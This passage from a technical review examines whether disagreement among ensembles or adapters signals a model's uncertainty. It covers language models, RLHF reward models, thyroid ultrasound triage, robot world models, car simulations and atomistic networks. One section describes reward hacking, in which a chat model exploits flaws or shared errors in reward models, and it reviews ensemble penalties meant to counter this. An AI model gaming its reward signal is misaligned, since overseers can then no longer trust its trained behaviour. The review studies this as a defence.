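These scores depend only on the averaged prediction, so they don't test whether disagreement is informative. Two other results suggest that much of the improvement doesn't need disagreement. SoRA, which learns how strongly to use each component of the adapter but makes a single prediction, had the lowest calibration error in chemistry. Zhang and colleagues also replaced their random masks with the masks' average values, which leaves a single network and therefore no disagreement, and report that its calibration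 remained competitive. Training with noise may therefore account for much of the gain. That would matter in practice, because prediction with ten sampled rank masks took six to eight times as long as with an ordinary adapter.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing disagreement in an experiment on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They generated answers from several posterior samples and used the share of exactly matching answers as the confidence score. The score's AUROC was 0.821 for rank masks, 0.819 for BLoB and 0.807 for training-free Bayesianization. These differences are within or close to the variation between runs. They did not compare these methods with repeated answers from a single adapter, so it is unclear how much the variation in parameters contributed.

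BaLoRA's main language results concern accuracy. On eight commonsense tasks, its average relative improvement in accuracy over an ordinary adapter was about 3% with Llama-2-7B and 5% with Llama-3-8B. Coscia and colleagues measured calibration on images rather than language, and the changes were small. On CIFAR-10, for example, the calibration error fell from 0.81% to 0.71%. They tested the spread itself by predicting the band gap (which affects how well a material conducts electricity) of porous crystals. The predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the actual error, compared with 0.31 for an ensemble of separately trained adapters. Both correlations are weak, but BaLoRA needed only one training run.

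### The same adapters scored in two ways

Manchingal and colleagues tested disagreement more directly, because they computed both the entropy of the averaged prediction and the mutual information from the same five adapters. They trained the adapters with different ranks, learning rates and resampled data, so some of the disagreement reflects those choices. They measured how well each quantity identified the model's own wrong answers and detected corrupted inputs, such as a question whose accompanying passage had been swapped for another. The table gives the AUROC for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

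| Questions | Own errors, entropy | Own errors, mutual information | Corrupted inputs, entropy | Corrupted inputs, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, conversations about a passage | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.830 | 0.854 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.847 | 0.787 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.693 | 0.699 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.766 | 0.767 |
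| ARC-Challenge, science exams | 0.834 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.702 |

Mutual information was worse at finding errors on all five sets. This is expected, since a model also makes mistakes on questions where every adapter is unsure in the same way, and mutual information subtracts that kind of uncertainty. It was better at detecting corrupted inputs on four sets, though by less than 0.01 on two of them.

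Manchingal and colleagues designed the score that did best on most of these tests. It is based on the lowest probability that any adapter gives to the chosen answer, and it reached 0.882 on corrupted TriviaQA passages. This probability is low if all the adapters are unsure or if only one of them gives the answer a low probability, so the score combines total uncertainty with disagreement. For open-ended questions, it also uses a different way of generating and grouping answers. The improvement therefore can't be credited to disagreement alone. With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, plain mutual information detected corrupted inputs better.

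### The Llama 3 experiment

In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) sampled a larger part of a language model. They fine-tuned the 218 million weights in the last attention layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on science textbooks. They ran ten chains of stochastic-gradient HMC in parallel and took one sample from each. The sampled models then predicted the missing last word of 100 scientific statements, first in English and then in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. The AUROC measures how well each uncertainty score separated the Samoan statements from the English ones.

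| Model and score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning, entropy | 0.62 |
| One fine-tuned model, entropy | 0.80 |
| Ten samples, entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.90 |
| Ten samples, mutual information | 0.95 |

Sommer and Rügamer cite this result as an improvement in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95. Two thirds of that gain came from averaging the predictions of the ten samples, and the rest from measuring their disagreement. Subtracting the average entropy makes sense here because a missing word can be hard to guess even in a familiar English sentence. With 100 statements in each language, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gain from measuring disagreement is plausible but not precisely measured.

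Duffield and colleagues also took all the samples from a single chain, but this did not improve the epistemic uncertainty. They suspect that the chain stayed in one region of the posterior. The parallel chains resemble a deep ensemble with a little noise added during training, and that noise becomes very small when the data set is large. Ten ordinary fine-tuning runs might therefore have done about as well, but the comparison doesn't include them.

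A simple language detector could tell Samoan from English. The experiment shows that disagreement confined to one layer can reveal a large change in the input, but it does not test whether disagreement reveals false statements in fluent English. The sampled models were also slightly worse at the original task than the single fine-tuned model, with a loss of 4.4 rather than 4.2 on the English statements.

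### Disagreement about a token and about an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. With K adapters, a program can compute the mutual information at every position t:

$$I_t = H\big(\bar p(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H\big(p_k(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

Here y_{<t} is the question and the text written so far. All the adapters receive the same text, and the program compares their probabilities for the next token.

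Measuring disagreement at the first token works well if the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. In open-ended answers, adapters can disagree about the wording while agreeing about the facts. Suppose two adapters are asked for the capital of France. One starts with "Paris" 90% of the time and with "The", as in "The capital is Paris", the other 10%. The second adapter has these percentages reversed. The mutual information at the first token is 0.368 nats, over half the maximum of 0.693 for two adapters, even though both always give the right answer. Manchingal and colleagues observed this problem on TriviaQA, where one adapter copied the lower-case format of the reference answers while the others used capitals, so the adapters hardly ever produced the same first token.

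Adding up the token values doesn't solve the problem. By the chain rule, the expected sum equals the mutual information of the whole answer only if each adapter is reweighted after every token by the probability it gave that token. When one adapter gives "The" nine times the probability another does, its relative weight should grow ninefold once "The" appears. If the weights stay equal, the sum can keep growing with the length of the answer, while the true value for five adapters can't exceed ln 5. Even the true value includes disagreement about phrasing, because two phrasings of one fact count as different answers.

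Manchingal and colleagues therefore group complete answers by meaning, much as semantic entropy does for repeated answers from one model. They merge two answers only if all five adapters, when prompted, classify them as equivalent. Each adapter's probability for a meaning is the sum of its probabilities for the phrasings in that group. The program gives an answer only if the lowest probability any adapter assigns to its meaning is above the highest probability any adapter assigns to any other meaning, after allowing for answers the program did not generate. On CoQA, it answered 31–48% of the questions, depending on the base model, but only 4–8% after the passages were swapped.

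Adapters can also agree because they share a base model. Manchingal and colleagues applied the same kind of rule to adapters trained on CoQA. With Gemma, the adapters agreed strongly enough to commit to an answer on 97% of harmful requests but only 38% of harmless instructions. The committed answers to harmful requests were refusals. CoQA does not teach a model to refuse, so this agreement almost certainly comes from the base model's safety training.

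### Using disagreement to guide a search

Token-level disagreement can also direct a model toward solutions it has not yet explored. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model write programs for four mathematical problems. One was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. A checker scores each program, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of program more likely. This tends to narrow the search to one type of solution, even though a discovery requires only a single exceptional program.

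Riaz and colleagues trained five adapters and computed the mutual information at every token of every program. Most tokens in a program are routine, so they averaged only the 7% with the most disagreement. They standardized this average within each group of eight programs to get a score U, then added a bonus to the usual training signal A, which measures how a program's reward compares with those of the others in its group:

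$$A' = A + \gamma\,\overline{|A|}\;U$$

The average size of A keeps the bonus in proportion to the rewards, and γ grows as the search narrows.

The best score rose on three of the four problems and fell very slightly on the other. For the circles, it rose from 2.6302 to 2.6359. This matches the best published result for the earlier method they built on, and took 384 programs instead of 25,600. Riaz and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed, so differences this small could be partly luck.

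All five adapters learned from the same programs, and in pilot runs they became almost identical within two or three training passes. To prevent this, Riaz and colleagues added a term that rewards adapters for responding to different directions in the input. Without this term, mutual information on the circle problem fell from 0.022 to 0.0000066, and the best score stayed at 2.6302. Removing the term also removed the bonus, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. The size of the disagreement also depends on how strongly training rewards diversity, so it is not an estimate of posterior uncertainty, though it may still point to useful places to search.

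### Penalizing answers on which reward models disagree

A program can check every solution to the circle problem exactly, but no program can check a chat model's helpfulness that way. Developers therefore often use a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. The chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, which may include answers that the reward model overrates. This problem is called reward hacking or overoptimization.

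One defense is to train several reward models and lower the score of any answer on which they disagree. With J reward models, the adjusted score is

$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}(r_j - \bar r)^2$$

where r_j is the score from model j, r̄ is the average score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that the penalty helps prevent a chat model from exploiting one faulty reward model. Suppose five models score one answer 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and another 5, 5, 5, 5 and 15. The second answer has the higher average, 7 against 6, but its variance is 16. With λ = 0.1 its adjusted score is 5.4, so the first answer wins. If all five models overrate an answer and score it 8, the penalty is zero.

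Afrin and Shihab (2026) review the earlier experiments in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. In 2023, Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both found that ensembles of reward models often reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before being fine-tuned as reward models than when they differ only in the fine-tuning. A chat model could still exploit failures that every member shared. Adapters on a shared base model have the same limit. Gleave and Irving had reported in 2022 that the estimated epistemic uncertainty of reward models was only weakly related to their errors.

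Afrin and Shihab derive how shared errors affect both the average score and the disagreement. If every reward model's error has variance σ² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

The two always add up to σ². For five models with σ² = 1, the values are:

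| Correlation of errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

When the accuracy of the individual reward models is held fixed, their average score is less accurate the more closely they agree. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If five models each give an answer a score of 8, its true quality could be 8, or it could be 3 with every model overrating it by 5. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact checker.

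Searching through many answers makes the shared error more costly. If a program generates K answers and picks the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab show that, under a condition on how often large errors occur, the expected overstatement of its quality is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

where v is the variance of the average's error for bell-shaped errors, leaving aside any offset that affects all answers to a question equally. With 32 answers and σ² = 1, this limit is 2.63 for one reward model and 2.04 for five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. With infinitely many such models it would still be 1.86.

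In tests with real reward models, four models reduced the variance of the error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. The real number may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab had to use another learned model as a stand-in for true quality, and any noise in the stand-in can't be distinguished from an error that all the reward models share.

Newer proposals make uncertainty a larger part of training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gets its uncertainty estimates from ensembles or from prompts to a language model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores, and penalizes answers whose scores are uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also argues for a distribution instead of a single score, and derives a formula that converts the distribution into one adjusted reward.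 When a single network predicts the distribution, the penalty no longer depends on disagreement between parameter samples.

Afrin and Shihab tested the disagreement penalty on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 12 problems, and adding the penalty raised this to 13. Ranking answers by the lowest of their five scores also gave 13, while the best single reward model gave 9. The whole ensemble's share of correct picks was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average for the five single models, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. A difference of one problem is too small to show whether the penalty helps, and the language model was weak, with only 3%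 of its answers correct.

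## Use in medicine, robotics, simulation and data selection

A disagreement penalty on reward models changes what a chat model learns. In other fields, a disagreement score prompts a more concrete action, such as a doctor reviewing a scan, a planner dropping an action, an engineer rerunning a simulation or a laboratory paying for another label. Most tests of these uses have relied on stored images, stored calculations or simulated robots. In those tests, no patient's treatment or physical machine depended on the score, so the results show how a threshold would have performed on those cases but not how people would have used the score.

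### Withholding scans from automatic triage

Most thyroid nodules are benign, but doctors take cells from suspicious ones with a fine-needle biopsy. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that sorts ultrasound images into three groups: no biopsy, biopsy, or review by a radiologist. A wrong "no biopsy" could delay cancer treatment, a wrong "biopsy" means a needless procedure, and every review takes a radiologist's time.

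The program uses five networks trained with different random seeds. All five began from the same pretrained image network, which may have limited how much they could disagree. In each run, Sadib and colleagues trained them on 3,000 of 5,000 images, adjusted their probabilities on 200 others and set the thresholds on another 400. They then tested the result on 1,000 new images, and repeated the procedure until every image had been tested.

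An image goes straight to review if the networks' mutual information is above a threshold. The threshold ranged from 0.0065 to 0.0111 nats across the runs, and 80% of the 400 images fell at or below it. For the remaining images, a low average probability of cancer leads to "no biopsy", a high one to "biopsy" and a middling one to review. The probability cutoffs had to make at least 98% of "no biopsy" suggestions and 95% of "biopsy" suggestions correct on the 400 images. On the test images, 31% went to review. Of the 443 "no biopsy" suggestions, 14 were for malignant nodules, an error rate of 3.2%, above the intended maximum of 2%.

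Sadib and colleagues also tried simpler scores in place of mutual information. The second column of the table shows the error rate among accepted images, averaged over every possible share of images withheld. Withholding images at random would give about 11%, the networks' overall error rate.

| Score | Average error rate among accepted images | Sent to review | Malignant images marked "no biopsy" |
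|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, five networks | 4.5% | 31.1% | 0.39% |
| Variance of probabilities, five networks | 3.6% | 30.0% | 0.22% |
| Confidence of the averaged prediction | 3.1% | 32.3% | 0.14% |
| Confidence of a single network | 3.2% | 33.3% | 0.26% |

Mutual information among the five networks identified errors much better than chance, but not as well as a single network's confidence. One reason is that mutual information is zero when every network gives a probability of 0.5, even though half of such predictions are wrong. The program's probability cutoffs catch those images anyway, so the choice of score matters less for the complete procedure. The differences in the last column are only a few images.

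Sadib and colleagues then trained a final set of five networks and applied it, with all thresholds fixed, to 614 images from another collection. The AUROC for recognizing cancer fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.19. The table gives the results for thresholds meant to let through different shares of images.

| Share the gate was meant to let through | Sent to review | "Biopsy" suggestions | Benign nodules among them |
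|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.7% | 94 | 23% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 178 | 35% |
| 80% | 63.0% | 221 | 38% |
| 90% | 74.3% | 152 | 23% |
| 95% | 73.9% | 154 | 23% |

Disagreement rose with the change, and the gate meant to pass half of the images passed only 21%. But the program's suggestions for the images that passed were far less reliable than intended. At most 5% of the "biopsy" suggestions should have been for benign nodules, but at the 80% setting 38% were. Part of the increase comes from the smaller share of cancers in the new collection, 38% instead of 71%, which alone would raise the share of benign nodules among these suggestions to about 17%. The error rate also doesn't fall steadily as the gate passes fewer images, probably because each gate setting had its own probability cutoffs.

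The study is retrospective. The first collection has no patient identifiers, so images of the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets. Nobody recorded what radiologists would have decided about the withheld images.

### Planning with a learned world model

A robot can plan by using a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after each possible action. The robot tries many action sequences in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. This favors sequences whose results the model overestimates, so some methods use several models and lower a sequence's score when their predictions disagree.

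As with reward models, the penalty fails if the models all overrate a result by similar amounts. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested whether disagreement tracks prediction error for a simulated running robot. Five predictors, trained from different random starts on top of the same fixed image network, forecast how features of the camera image would change. For situations and actions typical of a robot performing its task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error. Under random actions, the correlation was 0.027 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.08). In a further test, the correlation weakened as either the starting situation or the planned actions became less familiar.

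This is a serious problem for a planner that looks for new ways to reach its goal, because it may leave familiar behavior just when the penalty stops working. Similarly, a robot that explores by seeking out disagreement could pass over the states its models predict worst. On a physical robot, the result could be a fall or a collision. But Vakalis did not run a planner with the penalty, and the actions a planner selects are not random.

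The predictors also predicted more similar futures for different actions than actually occurred, and their forecasts drifted toward situations common in the training data. Models that all drift this way could agree and still be wrong, but Vakalis does not claim that this caused the low correlation.

Other designs had higher correlations over a range of familiar and less familiar conditions: 0.776 for three separately trained models of one type and 0.417 for three of another. Vakalis also combined the disagreement score with a measure of distance from the training data. This raised the correlation by 0.024 for the original predictors but lowered it by 0.020 and 0.028 for the other two types, so the combined score needs to be tested separately for each type of model.

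### Replacing engineering simulations

Simulating the airflow around a car is slow, so engineers train networks to imitate the simulator. They can then use an uncertainty score to decide which designs to run through the full simulation. If the score is low for an inaccurate prediction, a company may choose a car body that has more drag than expected or protects passengers less well in a crash.

In the Nvidia study *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 3,252 fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the rear. They compared an ensemble of five networks, dropout with 20 runs per prediction, and a network with a Gaussian process as its output layer. The tests included notchbacks, which have a separate trunk, and estate cars. In the table, coverage is the share of simulated values that fall inside the 95% intervals, and AUROC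 measures how well uncertainty separates each new body style from fastbacks.

| Method | Raw coverage, fastbacks | Rescaled coverage, fastbacks | Rescaled coverage, estates | AUROC, notchbacks | AUROC, estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 68% | 95% | 95% | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Dropout | 51% | 95% | 93% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Gaussian process | 90% | 95% | 91% | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Before rescaling, the ensemble and dropout were badly overconfident. Rescaling with 100 other fastbacks multiplied the ensemble's standard deviations by 2.6 to 3.4 and dropout's by 3.6 to 5.0. The Gaussian process was better calibrated before rescaling, mainly because it included a separate term for leftover error. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was only about a tenth of its total standard deviation.

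This kind of correction cannot help if the spread grows too little on unfamiliar designs. When the test cars changed from fastbacks to estates, the ensemble's pressure error grew by 35% but its spread grew by only 11%. In another test, which covered airflow around wings at angles outside the training range, dropout's errors were about twice as large as its rescaled intervals implied, and the Gaussian process's were 4.7 times as large.

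Tangsali and colleagues also predicted how a car's structure deforms in a crash, using dropout but no ensemble. In two of the seven new runs, the structure mainly rebounded. Dropout's errors in those two runs were 1.77 times those in the other five, but its rescaled spread was 17% lower. The intervals covered 98% of the values at selected points overall, and this high coverage did not reveal the larger errors in the two rebound runs.

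Treating errors at different points on a car's surface as independent can underestimate the uncertainty about drag. Drag is a sum over the whole surface, and errors at neighboring points often go in the same direction, so they cancel less than independent errors would. When Tangsali and colleagues instead computed drag separately with each network, the ensemble's standard deviation was 15 to 22 times larger. They still found no consistent relation between uncertainty about drag and the actual error.

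### Forces between atoms

Chemists use networks to predict the energies and forces in a group of atoms, which otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. A program can request such a calculation when the networks disagree. The danger is that a simulation can look normal but be wrong. Bi, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Full-data accuracy with fewer labels*, describe a simulated lithium electrolyte that ran stably even though its atoms took up unphysical arrangements.

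In *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that the raw 95% intervals of a five-network ensemble covered only 25.5% of the forces in liquid water. A single scale factor raised this to 93.1% but made the ensemble underconfident at other confidence levels. One factor can't be right for every arrangement of atoms and every direction of force. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.61 on water and 0.79 on silica glass at higher temperatures and faster deformation than in the training data, so a shift away from the training data does not always weaken the ranking.

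Disagreement can become a less reliable guide to error as inputs move further from the training data. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) squeezed and stretched simulated crystals of diamond, graphite and graphene in steps. They compared ensembles of 100 networks that differed in their random starts, resampled training data, dropout patterns or point in training. As the crystals left the range of the training data, the spread of predictions rose at first, but more slowly than the error. It then leveled off or fell while the error kept growing. With 100 networks in each ensemble, a shortage of samples is an unlikely explanation. Low disagreement can therefore occur on extremely unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.

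Kurniawan and colleagues suspected that the networks were overconfident outside their training range because of their activation function, whose output levels off for very large inputs. But the output had also levelled off near the training data, where predictions were good, and a network of a different design was overconfident outside its training range too.

Disagreement may be a better measure of uncertainty when the networks are more varied. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) combines eleven different pretrained models. On a large test set of materials, low disagreement among them almost never coincided with a large force error.

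### Choosing which data to label

A poor choice of examples to label wastes money but seldom does direct harm, and the choice doesn't require a calibrated score. According to the review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the usual method is to train three to eight networks and label the configurations on which they disagree most. The review also reports that this disagreement tracked the true error only weakly and unreliably in several recent comparisons. Disagreement can still be useful for choosing examples if training on them improves the model.

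Bi and colleagues tested disagreement as a way to choose new training data for a network trained only on liquid water. Each method chose which of 1,140 ice configurations to label, and about half of the test set was ice. With 50 labels, the average energy error was 2.2 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom for disagreement, 11.9 for random choice, and 3.1 for a score that needs only one network and measures how unusual an input's last-layer features are. On the worst 1% of test cases, the errors were 9.8 for disagreement and 103.7 for random choice. With 100 labels, the single-network score had an error of 1.7, against 2.3 for disagreement. Training on all 3,955 available configurations gave 1.3. The extra networks therefore helped only when labels were very scarce. The setting also suited disagreement, because everything unfamiliar in the pool was relevant to the test.

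Many pools contain unfamiliar inputs that nobody needs predictions for. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows that BALD, which picks the input with the highest mutual information, can then choose the most obscure and least relevant ones. It proposes the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures how much a candidate's label y would reveal about the label y* of a random input x* from the ones that matter:

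$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x^*}\big[\,I(y;\,y^* \mid x, x^*, D)\,\big]$$

Suppose four parameter samples give the label of interest probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. They give a relevant candidate's label the same probabilities, and an irrelevant candidate's label 1, 1, 0 and 0. The BALD score is 0.693 nats for the irrelevant candidate and 0.368 for the relevant one, so selecting by BALD would choose the irrelevant one. Learning its label would rule out two samples, but the remaining two would still give 0.9 and 0.1 for the label of interest, so the irrelevant candidate's EPIG is zero. The relevant candidate's EPIG is 0.222 nats.

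EPIG's advantage was largest when the pool contained many irrelevant inputs. Unlike BALD, it requires a sample of the inputs that matter. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), which introduced an early form of EPIG, found that BALD mostly selects inputs far from the data already seen, while EPIG also favors regions where test inputs are common.

Comparisons with random choice have given mixed results. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) used features from pretrained networks and found that EPIG clearly beat random choice in cases where BALD did not. On handwritten digits, switching to a different pretrained network removed BALD's convincing advantage over random choice. However, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found that BALD led to better models than choosing by total entropy, even where entropy better estimated how much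 could still be learned in the long run. So a score can be useful for choosing data even if it is not a good estimate of the remaining uncertainty.

Choosing a batch of examples by their individual scores can fill it with near-copies of one image. Two established remedies are to score the whole batch together or to add random noise to the scores. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) includes both in its comparisons.

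Most of these experiments hid labels that already existed. *Distilling an atomistic foundation model is all you need* (2026) is closer to real use because it used disagreement among pretrained models to decide which of a large model's force predictions to replace with new quantum-mechanical calculations. The researchers first used 2,000 labeled configurations to check that disagreement identified large errors. They then fixed the choice of models and their weights before applying the disagreement score to new data.

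### Before setting a threshold

Tests on a labeled pilot set of this kind should also include the simplest alternatives. In the thyroid study, one network's confidence would have required less computation than five networks' mutual information and been better at finding errors. The comparison has to be made on the decision the score will be used for, since a score that is good for choosing training data may be poor for withholding diagnoses.

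Users who read the spread as a margin of error need to correct its scale for the quantity they care about. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) found that uncertainty calibrated on energies was overconfident about the forces on boron and fluorine atoms. The correction may not need much data. In *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), performance leveled off after about 25 to 50 labeled configurations.

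Setting a cutoff that keeps errors rare requires more data. To be 95% sure that fewer than 2% of "no biopsy" suggestions are wrong, one needs about 150 such suggestions with no mistakes. The 400 images that Sadib and colleagues used to set thresholds would yield only about 35. With so few, their lower probability cutoff ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 across the five runs, and the share of images sent to review ranged from 23% to 39%. In the second collection, all six "no biopsy" suggestions were correct, but that is compatible with an error rate as high as 39%.

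The threshold also needs testing on changes likely in use, such as another hospital's scanner or a new body style, to check that the spread grows about as fast as the error. Disagreement can fall again very far from the training data, so a separate distance alarm is safer than relying on disagreement where such inputs may occur. The world-model results show that this benefit does not necessarily extend to mixing distance into the disagreement score.

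After deployment, the share of cases above the threshold can be monitored easily without labels. In the second thyroid collection, that share was 79% instead of the intended 50%, a clear sign that the old threshold no longer fit. A normal share is less informative, since the spread did not rise in the two worst crash runs. Finding such errors requires checking a random sample of cases on which the networks agree.
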